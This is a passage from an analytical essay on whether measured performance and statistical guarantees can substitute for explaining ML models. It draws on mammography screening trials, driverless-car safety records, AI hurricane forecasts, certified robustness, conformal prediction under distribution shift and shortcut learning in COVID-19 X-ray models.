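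MASAI's results also don't show how much each of the program's functions contributed. The program determined how many people read each scan, marked suspicious areas, and gave radiologists a risk score before they started reading. Hernström and colleagues call the effect of the scores a "beneficial bias", because radiologists who know that cancer is rare among low-scoring scans and common among high-scoring ones should raise fewer false alarms in the first group and miss fewer cancers in the second. Detection rose by 29% in MASAI, but by only 4–5% in two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, that added AI to screening in other ways. Different software may account for some of that difference, and the way radiologists used it may account for the rest.

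The marks make it harder to cite MASAI as a success for unexplained models. A circle on a scan shows the radiologist where to look, though not why the program flagged the spot. She can then judge the spot using what she knows about tumours, in effect supplying the reasons herself. No group in the trial received scores without marks, so nobody knows how much the marks helped. For the same reason, MASAI can't be cited as evidence that explanations are necessary.

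Overall figures may also hide a weakness in one kind of case. In a trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists with AI found more cancers of most types but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31, against 40 in the comparison group), which can be subtle on a mammogram. With numbers this small, the true effect could be anything from half as many found to about a quarter more. The trial was large enough to settle the question it was designed for, but it could not establish whether AI makes radiologists more likely to miss lobular cancers.

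### Another version, another country

The MASAI team tested version 1.7 of Transpara. When they published the final results in January 2026, the manufacturer had been offering version 2.1 for over a year. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran both versions on 117,709 stored scans from Norway's screening programme, already knowing which of the women had developed cancer.

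The new version was better on average. Its AUC rose from 0.908 to 0.928, and it gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. Among the 200 interval cancers, the number with a top score went from 90 to 89, but 23 cancers had gained the top score and 24 had lost it. Under MASAI's rules, a scan that loses its top score no longer gets a second reader, so the update would have changed which women got extra scrutiny.

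In 20 of those 24 cases, both original radiologists had seen nothing wrong, so a second reader might not have helped. Version 2.1 may well do better than 1.7 in a full trial, and Larsen and colleagues suggest it may find even more cancers. But this is a prediction, and the new version also gave the top score to more of the scans that had led to false alarms, 963 compared with 774 for version 1.7.

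A change of place can have similar effects. The manufacturer had calibrated Transpara to put about a tenth of scans at each score. In MASAI, which used General Electric machines, only 7.2% of scans scored 10, compared with 10.1% in Norway, where the same version was used with Siemens machines. The women's ages also differed, so the machines may not be the cause. Still, a service that planned its staffing around one site's figure would have been wrong at the other.

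*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a study of Google's mammography program in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). On 115,973 old scans from five screening services, the program found a higher share of cancers than the first radiologist had. The researchers then ran it live at 12 sites without letting it affect anyone's care. They found a distribution shift large enough that they had to reset the threshold at which the program flags a scan as suspicious. This silent trial revealed the problem without anyone explaining the model and without putting patients at risk.

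An operating record from ordinary use covers more variety than a trial but gives weaker evidence of cause. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann et al., 2025) found that detection was about 18% higher with AI in Germany's national programme. But radiologists chose when to use it. If they tended to use it for different patients, or if keener radiologists used it more, some of the gain would not be due to the AI. The study adjusted for some of these differences, but only random assignment can account for unrecorded ones.

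England's EDITH trial, which began in November 2026, combines random assignment with much more variety. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The trial's entry in a public register, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), lists about 30 planned screening centres and three groups. In one group, two experts read the scans. In another, AI replaces the second reader, and in the third, AI sorts scans for one or two readers, much as in MASAI.

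EDITH tests whether the Swedish result transfers. Its participants are mostly aged 50 to 70, whereas MASAI's started at 40, and they are screened every three years instead of every two years or less. Each centre will use one approved AI tool, chosen at random. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that the original plan had five tools. EDITH makes the U in R(f, U) much larger. If detection rises at nearly all the centres, a hospital elsewhere will have far better grounds for expecting the same than MASAI's four neighbouring sites can give.

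EDITH's design has limits too. With five tools and 30 centres, each tool would run at only about six centres, which makes it hard to tell a poor tool from an unusual group of centres. The researchers plan to address this by running all the tools on the same stored scans near the end of the trial. They will compare accuracy by machine, age, ethnicity and breast density. MASAI could not compare ethnic groups because it didn't record ethnicity. The first analysis will cover only cancers found and women recalled. Results on interval cancers will come later, after a second screening round or more than three years of follow-up, and the tools may well have changed again by then. Since at least one expert will read every scan, EDITH won't show how the software performs alone either.

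### How many clean cases rule out a rare failure

The MASAI trial could measure interval cancers because there were 175 of them. Many of the model failures that people fear most are far rarer, so the best available evidence about them is often that none has happened yet.

Suppose a model fails on each case with probability p, and the cases are independent. The chance of n cases in a row without a failure is

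(1 − p)^n

Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible, at the 95% level, with a clean record:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in 3/n comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, n cases in a row without a failure would happen less than one time in twenty. So 300 clean cases show only that the rate is probably below 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean cases, or about 47,000 cases if there is one failure.

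The assumption of independence matters at least as much as the number of cases. Suppose a model has read 1,000 scans at each of 30 hospitals without a serious mistake. If mistakes occur independently, the 30,000 scans support the 1-in-10,000 figure. But if the fault appears only with a certain make of scanner, all the scans from one hospital are a single test. The record then amounts to 30 tests, which is compatible with the model failing at nearly one hospital in ten. Collecting another million scans from the same hospitals wouldn't improve that figure.

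### Driverless cars

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving vehicles in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report. Road accidents in the United States kill about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. By the 3/n rule, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

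Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes much longer. If they were 20% safer, the fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have a good chance of showing it. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove their cars safe by test-driving alone before selling them to the public.

Evidence about less severe crashes builds up faster because they happen more often, and fleets are now much larger than a hundred cars. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has published the most detailed record. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared its crash rate over its first 56.7 million miles without a human driver with estimates of how often people crash on similar roads. They found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer in which a pedestrian was hurt. The researchers work for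 Waymo, but they used crash reports that companies must file with the federal government. Waymo's own figures up to September 2025 cover 127 million miles and show about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes.

This is strong evidence that the taxis injure fewer people than human drivers would in those places. An advocate of reliabilism could fairly point out that nobody needed to understand how the software works internally to get this evidence. The same record could establish much less about deaths. Even if no one had died in 127 million miles, the 3/n rule would exclude only death rates above 2.4 per 100 million miles, which is more than twice the national average for human drivers.

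A system with a low crash rate can also have a systematic fault. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 vehicles because they could drive past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, which is illegal throughout the United States. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted around twenty such cases, some after Waymo said it had updated the software. No child had been hurt, so the fault did not appear in the injury statistics.

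The relevant sample size for this fault is the number of times a Waymo car has met a stopped school bus, and total mileage is a very poor guide to that number. People outside the company discovered the violations because they were watching for this particular kind of mistake, some of them with cameras on the buses. This counts in favour of testing, since nobody had to interpret the model to discover the fault. But it also shows that the value of an operating record depends on which outcomes someone has decided to count. To correct the fault, engineers still had to work out what in the software was causing it.

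Software updates make it even harder to accumulate enough miles. When a company changes its software in response to a fault, miles driven with the old version are evidence about the new one only if the two behave alike in the ways that matter. Suppose 3,000 cars drove day and night at 25 miles an hour and got new software every month. Each version would cover about 55 million miles, a fifth of what Kalra and Paddock's simplest test requires. No version would be driven far enough to meet that requirement before it was replaced, and adding the miles from all earlier versions would mean assuming that no update had introduced a new fault.

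Most people would settle somewhere between these extremes, depending on what they know about the update. Engineers who can show that a change affects only parking have a good reason to keep the old record for motorway driving, but showing this takes a modest explanation of the system, which the mileage can't provide. The alternative is to test the new version on old cases, as Larsen and colleagues did with Transpara. This works well for mammograms, which stay the same whatever the program does, but less well for cars, because other drivers would have reacted differently if the car had braked or turned. Engineers have to simulate those reactions.

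Expanding to a new city raises the same question, even if the software doesn't change. Streets, weather and local driving habits differ, and a hundred million miles in Phoenix and San Francisco may include very little driving in snow. Earlier in 2025, Waymo had started service in both Austin and Atlanta, where people reported the school-bus violations. That doesn't show the expansion caused the violations, since cameras on Austin's buses made them unusually easy to catch there. If the cameras explain the reports, Waymo's cars may have been making the same mistake in cities where it started earlier, without anyone recording it.

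### Hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasting is close to an ideal setting for unexplained models. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center publish a storm's expected position up to five days ahead. People can check those forecasts within five days, whereas an interval cancer can take two years to appear, and they can score competing models on the same storms. Using a model also doesn't alter the outcome it predicts, as treatment did for the asthmatics with pneumonia.

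Conventional weather models use equations of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will move. Google DeepMind's model learned instead from records of past weather, and forecasters can't trace how it reaches a prediction in the same way. They use it because its predictions have scored well for accuracy. WPLG Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) calls the 2025 season a coming-of-age story for such models, which had existed since about 2022. The National Hurricane Center first used DeepMind's model in its official forecasts that year. Hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy says in Meszaros's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) that by the end of the season the model was already among the best at predicting both the path and the strength of storms.

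DeepMind's model has performed well since then. Its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), the meteorologist Michael Lowry compared the model with the center's official forecasts for the season up to 6 September. It predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30% at five days, and their strength about as well. In October, it correctly forecast from the outset that Hurricane Isaias would head for the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models at first forecast south-eastern Louisiana.

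Isaias is a single storm, so success on it proves little. The season's average is better evidence, but it depends on which storms formed. Meszaros reports that the first Atlantic hurricane of 2026 appeared in October, so any Atlantic storms in Lowry's September figures were below hurricane strength. The 2025 season was a harder test because it included three storms of Category 5, the highest category. Forecasters still compare the model with several others and make the final decision themselves, which limits the damage from any one bad prediction.

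Constant scoring can't show how the model would handle a storm stronger than any in its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this with FourCastNet, an earlier AI weather model, in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?* They trained one version on all global weather from 1979 to 2015, and another on the same data with every tropical cyclone of Category 3 or above removed. They then used both to forecast real Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

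The version of the weather model trained without strong storms couldn't forecast Category 5 storms accurately. It had not learned from weak storms how a strong one develops. Yet the two versions were about equally accurate on global weather overall, so someone comparing those scores would have had no reason to prefer either and would have discovered the difference only when a dangerous storm arrived.

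FourCastNet did much better when the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, such as the North Atlantic, than when its training data contained none at all. It could still forecast Category 5 storms in that basin with some skill, apparently by applying what it had learned from strong storms elsewhere.

Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to share the weakness, because they learn in similar ways. This is plausible, but DeepMind's model is newer and specialises in cyclones, and its training data include severe ones. Its record is probably good reason to trust it for most hurricanes. The experiment raises doubts mainly about storms more extreme than any on record, for which a physics-based model at least has equations that don't depend on data from similar storms.

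Sun and colleagues' experiment is a test of performance, since it didn't require them to look inside FourCastNet. Testers can do the same with other models by holding back the most extreme patients, roads or markets from training and checking how the models perform on them. But as with choosing U, they have to know which differences matter. Storm strength was an easy choice because meteorologists already had a scale for it.

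## Mathematical guarantees and the conditions they depend on

Mathematical guarantees seem to remove the need to know in advance which differences matter, because a proof covers every case of a stated kind, including cases nobody thought to try. Certified robustness guarantees that a model's answer won't change if someone alters the input by less than a stated amount. Conformal prediction guarantees that a set of predicted answers will contain the true one at least, say, 90% of the time. Neither requires anyone to know how the model works, so if the conditions of the proofs hold, these guarantees are about the best evidence there could be that robust performance can substitute for explanation.

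### Randomised smoothing

An attacker can usually make an image classifier misclassify a photograph by changing it so slightly that people see no difference. Researchers proposed many defences, but stronger attacks later broke many of them. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee that holds against every attack below a certain size, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

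Their method puts an existing classifier to a vote:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel. The noise follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the classifier on each copy. The most common answer becomes the prediction of the new, "smoothed" model.
3. Estimate p_A, the probability that the classifier gives the winning answer on a noisy copy, and p_B, the same probability for the runner-up.
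4. Certify the radius

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.99 becomes 2.33 and 0.01 becomes −2.33. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.99 and p_B is 0.01, then R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. No change to the image smaller than 1.16 can alter the smoothed model's answer. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, which are on a scale from 0 to 1.

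The proof works because altering the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the alteration is small, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so most of the votes can't change. Cohen and colleagues worked out which possible classifier would lose votes fastest as the cloud moves. In the example, even that classifier would give the winning answer on 91% of copies after a change of size 0.5, and on 63% after a change of size 1. At 1.16 that answer's share falls to half, and the guarantee ends. The proof assumes nothing about the classifier, which could be a neural network of any size.

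Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so in practice the certificate depends on a sample of votes and has a small chance of being wrong. Even if 10,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the true share could be slightly below 100%, which limits the radius to about 3.2σ at 99.9% confidence.

More noise allows larger radii but makes images harder to recognise. The table shows the effect on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a radius at least as large as stated. Figures in brackets are the same model's accuracy on unaltered images. The newer figures come from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025), which used a second network to remove the noise before classifying each copy, and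 trained the classifier on cases where the noise removal went badly.

| Radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 74% (79%) |
| 1.0 | 37% (57%) | 64% (79%) |
| 2.0 | 19% (57%) | 40% (68%) |
| 3.0 | 12% (44%) | 29% (68%) |

This is rapid progress, though the 2025 figures come from only 100 images, so the 64% could easily be ten points too high or too low. Certification is also slow. According to *RRISE* (2026), Cohen and colleagues' procedure uses up to 100,000 noisy copies per image, and certifying ImageNet's 50,000 test images takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. That is nearly two minutes per image, which may be fast enough for breast screening but is too slow for a self-driving car.

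Another approach builds a network whose output can change only slowly as its input changes, so it needs no voting. If the output can't move by more than K for each unit the input moves, and the winning answer leads by a margin m, no input change smaller than m/K can overturn that answer. This certificate has no sampling error, but it has been much harder to achieve on realistic images. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) raised the best certified accuracy of this kind on ImageNet at radius 1 from 14.2% to 22.4%, using a model that gets only 41% of unaltered images right.

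### Why a new scanner falls outside the radius

A radius of 1 is small for an image, even though pixel values run only from 0 to 1, because an image has so many pixels. Cohen and colleagues note that a change of that size could alter 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255. If the change is spread evenly over a colour photograph 224 pixels on each side, every value moves by less than one level.

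A new scanner can easily change an image by far more than the certified radius. Brightening such a photograph by 10 levels, which a person would barely notice, is a change of about 15, or about thirteen times the radius in the worked example. A slightly different zoom or a patient lying at another angle also changes most of the pixels. The model may still give the same answer on these images, but the certificate can't guarantee it, because Cohen and colleagues also proved that for any change beyond the radius, some classifier with the same votes would switch its answer.

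A new population is even further from the conditions of the proof, because young patients at a university clinic aren't slightly altered copies of the elderly patients in the training data. The clinic can certify each young patient's scan separately, but the certificate only guarantees that small changes to the scan won't change the smoothed model's answer, which may still be wrong. In R(f, U), U contains only the distributions one can reach by slightly altering each original image, so it represents file tampering by an attacker well but a hospital's change of equipment poorly.

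Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, tested smoothed models on small photographs with added fog, frost or snow, or with changes in brightness or contrast. In the worst cases, the average certified radius, counting wrong answers as zero, fell by more than half. Other models, trained for robustness but without certificates, stayed accurate on the same images, so the images weren't simply too hard. Training the smoothed models on more varied distortions recovered a good part of the loss. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, tested a different family of certified models and found that, on handwritten digits, training for certification helped against some distortions it had not been designed for but failed against changes in brightness.

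Researchers can instead certify a model against a particular distortion. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) does this for several, including shear, which slants an image sideways. The procedure certified 76 of 100 correctly classified images at a shear setting of 0.1, but only 4 at 0.2. Some of the other 96 may still be robust, because the procedure had a limit of 20 minutes per image, but it offers no assurance about them. Such certificates are much closer to what a hospital needs, but they require someone to describe the distortion mathematically in advance, and nobody has a formula for all the differences between two hospitals.

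### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed in the early 2000s, provides a guarantee about how often a model's answers will be right, but not about each individual input. The model returns a range or set of answers instead of a single one, and the method determines how large that range or set has to be.

Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts how many days a patient will stay. The usual recipe, which Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, set out before extending it, goes as follows:

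1. Take n past patients whose records played no part in training. These are the calibration cases.
2. Give each one a score that measures how badly the model did. Here the score is the number of days by which the prediction was wrong.
3. Choose α, the share of mistakes the hospital will tolerate. Sort the scores and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold. (The brackets mean "round up".)
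4. For a new patient, return every length of stay whose score would be no higher than the threshold.

With 999 calibration patients and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 900th smallest score, because 1,000 × 0.9 = 900. If that score is 3 days and the model predicts a stay of 7 days, the hospital gets a range of 4 to 10 days. For a diagnosis, the score could be based on the model's probability for the true disease, and the result would be a set such as "pneumonia or heart failure".

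The proof starts by adding the new patient's score to the other 999. If nothing distinguishes the new patient from the rest, that score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so it has a 900 in 1,000 chance of being among the lowest 900. Whenever it is, the range contains the true answer. Coverage, the share of cases in which that happens, is therefore at least 1 − α.

Exchangeability is the technical name for the condition that nothing distinguishes the new patient. Data are exchangeable if every order of the cases is equally probable, so that someone who saw the records shuffled couldn't tell which one came last. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, but patients from before and after a change of treatment generally aren't.

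The coverage guarantee doesn't depend on the model's accuracy. A model that learned nothing useful would still get 90% coverage, but its ranges would be too wide to help anyone. The guarantee makes conformal prediction attractive to reliabilists. Grote complained that computational reliabilism sets no minimum level of reliability, and conformal prediction lets a hospital choose a level and achieve it with any black-box model, as long as the data are exchangeable.

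Even then, the 90% is an average over possible sets of calibration patients as well as over new patients. With 999 calibration cases, a particular hospital's coverage will usually be between 88% and 92%. With 99, it could be from about 84% to 96%. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns of this problem and tries to reduce it by using the available data more efficiently.

### Coverage for everyone and coverage for one group

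A method can reach 90% coverage on average and still do very badly for one group. Suppose 1 scan in 100 shows a tumour. If the predicted sets contain the right answer for 91 of every 99 healthy women but never for a woman with a tumour, coverage is 91% and the guarantee holds. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) finds that ordinary conformal prediction does not guarantee coverage for individual diagnoses. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) reports a similar problem in MIMIC-IV, a large database of American hospital records, where overall coverage reached the target but coverage for several clinically important patient groups did not.

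A hospital can fix this for any group it can identify by calibrating separately on that group's members. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves this by applying the same ranking argument to the group's cases alone. But the hospital needs enough cases from each group. At 90% coverage, the method needs at least nine calibration cases to produce a threshold, and far more to produce a stable one. Each patient also belongs to many groups at once. Ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether a patient has asthma, divide patients into 1,024 groups, which is more than the number of calibration patients in the example.

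So somebody has to choose the groups and may miss one that matters, as in the pneumonia case. The method in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction* is designed to improve coverage across groups without a list of sensitive characteristics. That may help, but conformal prediction still can't guarantee that an individual patient's range has a 90% chance of being right.

### Repairing the guarantee after a shift

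If only the inputs have shifted, reweighting the calibration cases to resemble the new setting can, in theory, restore coverage exactly. Barber and colleagues credit this method to Tibshirani and others, who showed in 2019 that it works. Suppose patients under forty make up 10% of the calibration data but 50% of the patients at a new clinic. Each calibration patient under forty gets a weight of 5 (50 ÷ 10), and each older one gets a weight of 5/9 (50 ÷ 90). The clinic takes the threshold from the weighted scores, and coverage returns to 90%.

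This repair requires a pure covariate shift and weights that the clinic knows or can estimate well. The weights are simple to estimate for one yes-or-no fact but very hard to estimate for forty measurements or an X-ray. A similar repair exists for label shift, and *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions* recommends it to clinics that know from past records how common each diagnosis is.

Reweighting may not restore coverage on real data. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* describes a model that sorts pancreatic cancers into two types, tested on patients from a different study. Conformal prediction covered 84.7% of patients both with and without reweighting, short of the 95% target. Reweighting most likely failed to help because more than the inputs had changed, although poorly estimated weights would have the same effect.

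Barber and colleagues asked what remains of the guarantee if nobody knows what kind of shift has occurred. They proved that

loss of coverage ≤ Σ w_i × d(Z, Zⁱ) / (1 + Σ w_i)

Z is the sequence of calibration cases followed by the new case, and Zⁱ is the same sequence with the new case and case i swapped. The distance d is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if an observer could always tell them apart. The w_i are weights between 0 and 1 that the user fixes in advance. If the data are exchangeable, swapping does not change the distribution, so every distance is 0 and the original guarantee holds.

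For independent cases, each distance in the formula is at most 2t − t², where t is the total variation distance between the distributions of the old and new cases. If two hospitals differ by t = 0.02, a 90% guarantee drops to about 86%. If t = 0.3, it drops to 39%. These are worst cases, and the real loss may be much smaller.

Giving less weight to older cases helps conformal prediction handle gradual change. On records of Australian electricity use, ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% coverage target for a long stretch, while Barber and colleagues' weighted version stayed close to it. The weights wouldn't help a hospital that replaced its scanner yesterday, since even its most recent cases come from the old scanner.

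Most users can't calculate the bound. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls estimating total variation from samples impractical and proposes substitutes that don't require knowing the new outcomes. The distance can also reach its maximum for a harmless reason. If a new scanner prints a different serial number in the corner of every image, an observer can always tell the new images from the old ones, so t = 1 and the bound guarantees nothing, even if the model ignores that corner.

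Barber and colleagues therefore give a tighter version that compares only the model's errors in the two settings. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) tightens it further and includes an example where the older bound guarantees nothing but the new one still supports 90%. But measuring a model's errors in a new hospital requires patients whose true outcomes are known, and a hospital with such patients can directly count how often the model's ranges were right. Without known outcomes, someone has to judge whether a change affects the errors, and that depends on what information the model uses.

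### How much coverage models have lost

Three recent studies calibrated models on one dataset, aiming for 90% coverage, and tested them on another. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* tested a skin-lesion classifier on images from different devices. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested chronic kidney disease models on a different patient population. *The dashboard says "perfect"* tested network attack detectors on traffic from another year.

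| Task | Coverage on data like the calibration data | Coverage in the new setting |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 90% | 84% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 97% | 22–25% |
| Network attacks | about 90% | 15–38% |

In one variant of the network detector, coverage fell to 2%. The table doesn't show what a typical hospital should expect, because researchers who study this problem look for settings where the data differ. But the same stated guarantee of 90% coverage nearly held in one case and was worthless in the others.

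Two of the kidney models also showed no outward sign of failure. They returned a single confident diagnosis for at least 99% of the new patients, but about three-quarters of the diagnoses were wrong. The network detectors' failures were easier to notice because the share of cases without a single answer rose sharply, and staff could monitor that share without knowing the true answers.

Conformal prediction replaces a question about the model with one about the setting, which is whether the calibration cases are enough like future cases. This is often useful because a hospital can answer the second question without examining how the model works, by collecting outcomes for local patients. Twenty patients would be enough to reveal a drop in coverage to 25%, though telling 84% from 90% would take a few hundred. The hospital can then recalibrate on those patients, as *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions*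 advises, and the guarantee holds again until something else changes. This approach works less well if outcomes arrive slowly. A screening service that had to wait two years for interval cancers would be relying on an unverified guarantee until then.

### Eight supply-chain tasks through COVID-19

Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, asked whether it was possible to predict which guarantees would fail. The study used a company's sales records for eight tasks, each of which was to predict a detail of an order, such as its payment terms or the office that handled it. Lee trained models on orders from before February 2020, calibrated them on orders from February to July 2020, and tested them on later ones. The target coverage was 90%. Each task had more than 35,000 calibration cases, so small samples can't explain the results.

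The models were gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Before looking at the later orders, Lee used SHAP, which divides credit for a prediction among the inputs, to find the share of each model's total credit that went to its most important input. The table gives this share beside the average coverage over 50 training runs.

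| What the model predicts | Credit to top input | Coverage, early 2020 | Coverage later | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 54% | 90.8% | 13.7% | 77.1 |
| Shipping condition | 51% | 93.5% | 21.8% | 71.6 |
| Shipping point | 49% | 91.2% | 72.7% | 18.5 |
| Sales group | 47% | 83.6% | 12.4% | 71.2 |
| Sales office | 43% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1 |
| Delivery terms, per item | 29% | 95.0% | 83.7% | 11.3 |
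| Plant | 24% | 92.0% | 81.4% | 10.6 |
| Delivery terms, per order | 24% | 95.5% | 87.0% | 8.5 |

All eight models covered the same months at the same company, yet one lost almost nothing and three lost more than 70 points. In a comparison run on orders from 2018 and 2019, no task lost more than about 2 points. Three standard methods for detecting distribution shift correctly detected it on all eight tasks, but the size of the shift they measured had almost no relation to the size of the loss (a rank correlation of at most 0.19, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched perfectly). The share of credit going to the top input had a correlation of 0.833 with the loss, and 0.853 after Lee added eight tasks from other fields.

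The reason is fairly clear in two of the worst cases. The models for shipping condition and sales group relied most on the order's document number, which was bound to stop working as a predictor because later orders have new numbers. An experienced clerk who saw the document number ranked as the most important input would have distrusted either model without calculating anything. The model for sales office relied partly on which branch of the company made the sale, and most branches stayed the same.

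This is some evidence against the strong substitution claim. The guarantee and the shift detectors treat the model as a black box, and they couldn't distinguish the harmless cases from the disastrous ones, whereas a crude check of what each model relied on mostly could. Counting the errors in a few weeks of later orders would also have exposed the worst failures, but only after some orders had been processed badly. That may be acceptable for a supply chain, but it is harder to accept if the errors are missed diagnoses.

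The study is also small. Lee proposed treating a model as vulnerable if more than 40% of the credit goes to one input, but chose that threshold after seeing the eight supply-chain tasks. Among the eight added tasks, the threshold identified one of the two serious failures. Four of the added tasks involved no real shift, so it was easy to predict correctly that performance would hold up. Lee also tried other summaries of the credit scores, such as the share going to the top two or three inputs, but none had a statistically significant relation to the losses across the original eight tasks.

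Puzzlingly, accuracy on the shipping-condition task rose by about 12 points between the two periods while coverage collapsed. A set that always included the model's top-ranked answer would be right at least as often as the model, so some of the sets may have been empty. If so, part of the coverage loss comes from how this version of conformal prediction builds its sets, and the predictions did not deteriorate as much as the table suggests.

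The pattern was also specific to gradient-boosted trees. It was strongest for the software in the main experiment, weaker for two other boosting programs (0.667 and 0.548), and weaker still for random forests, which train their trees independently (0.30). For a small neural network it was 0.43, too low to distinguish from chance with eight tasks. On the sales group and payment terms tasks, the network's top input received only about 28% of the credit, well below Lee's threshold, but coverage then fell by 78 and 61 points.

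## Why good performance fails to carry over to new settings

The document numbers in Lee's supply-chain study were a shortcut, because they predicted the answer only until new orders got new numbers. Shortcuts are the best-known reason a model does well in one setting and badly in another. Good performance can also fail to carry over because a developer chose arbitrarily among many models that tied on the test set, or because a clinic uses a sound model in conditions that prevent it from helping anyone.

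### What the COVID-19 models had learned

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way to find out what they relied on.

The 408 training X-rays of COVID patients came from journal articles and websites, while the 112,120 X-rays of other patients came from a single American hospital. Anything that distinguished the two sets, such as the style of the lettering on the image, therefore also predicted the diagnosis.

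The networks did very well on held-back images from the same two sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain. Heat maps highlighted left/right markers, arrows left over from journal figures, and the edges of the image. DeGrave and colleagues then edited images to check whether such features affected the predictions. Giving an X-ray the kind of side marker more common among COVID patients raised the predicted odds of COVID more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Moving the collarbones up to the top border also raised the odds, apparently because patients' shoulders sat at different heights in the two sources.

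The drop in performance remained when the researchers counted as positive only the X-rays in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID. This suggests that the drop did not occur simply because the Spanish patients had less visible disease. Simpler models, including a logistic regression, did no better at the new hospitals.

Better data collection only partly solves the problem. The researchers also trained networks on the Valencia images, which came from one region and one research team, and those networks did badly on the American and online images. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports slightly more encouraging results. It looked for differences in sharpness and contrast that would reveal the diagnosis, and found them in a public collection assembled by computer scientists but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three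 could still contain other shortcuts.

Some shortcuts also work at a new hospital. A network can recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray almost anywhere, so if more men than women have COVID at both the original hospital and the new one, it can score above chance at both without detecting any disease. External validation, which means testing a model on data from a place or time not used to build it, would not expose this shortcut.

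DeGrave and colleagues conclude that hospitals should require explanation before using such models. Their experiment only partly supports this, because the Spanish test revealed a serious problem before anyone made a heat map. The heat maps suggested the cause and gave a reason to doubt even the half of the performance that remained in that test.

Models can also learn shortcuts from signs of doctors' judgement. One skin-cancer model relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), the computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo describes a model for collapsed lungs that picked up on chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosis. Such a model can score well on old records and still miss the undiagnosed patients it is meant to identify. As with the asthma rule, more records of the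 same kind won't fix this.

### Models that tie on the test set

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that models trained identically often have different faults, whereas a shortcut that works on the training data should give them all much the same one. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. This becomes a problem when those models make different predictions on data from elsewhere.

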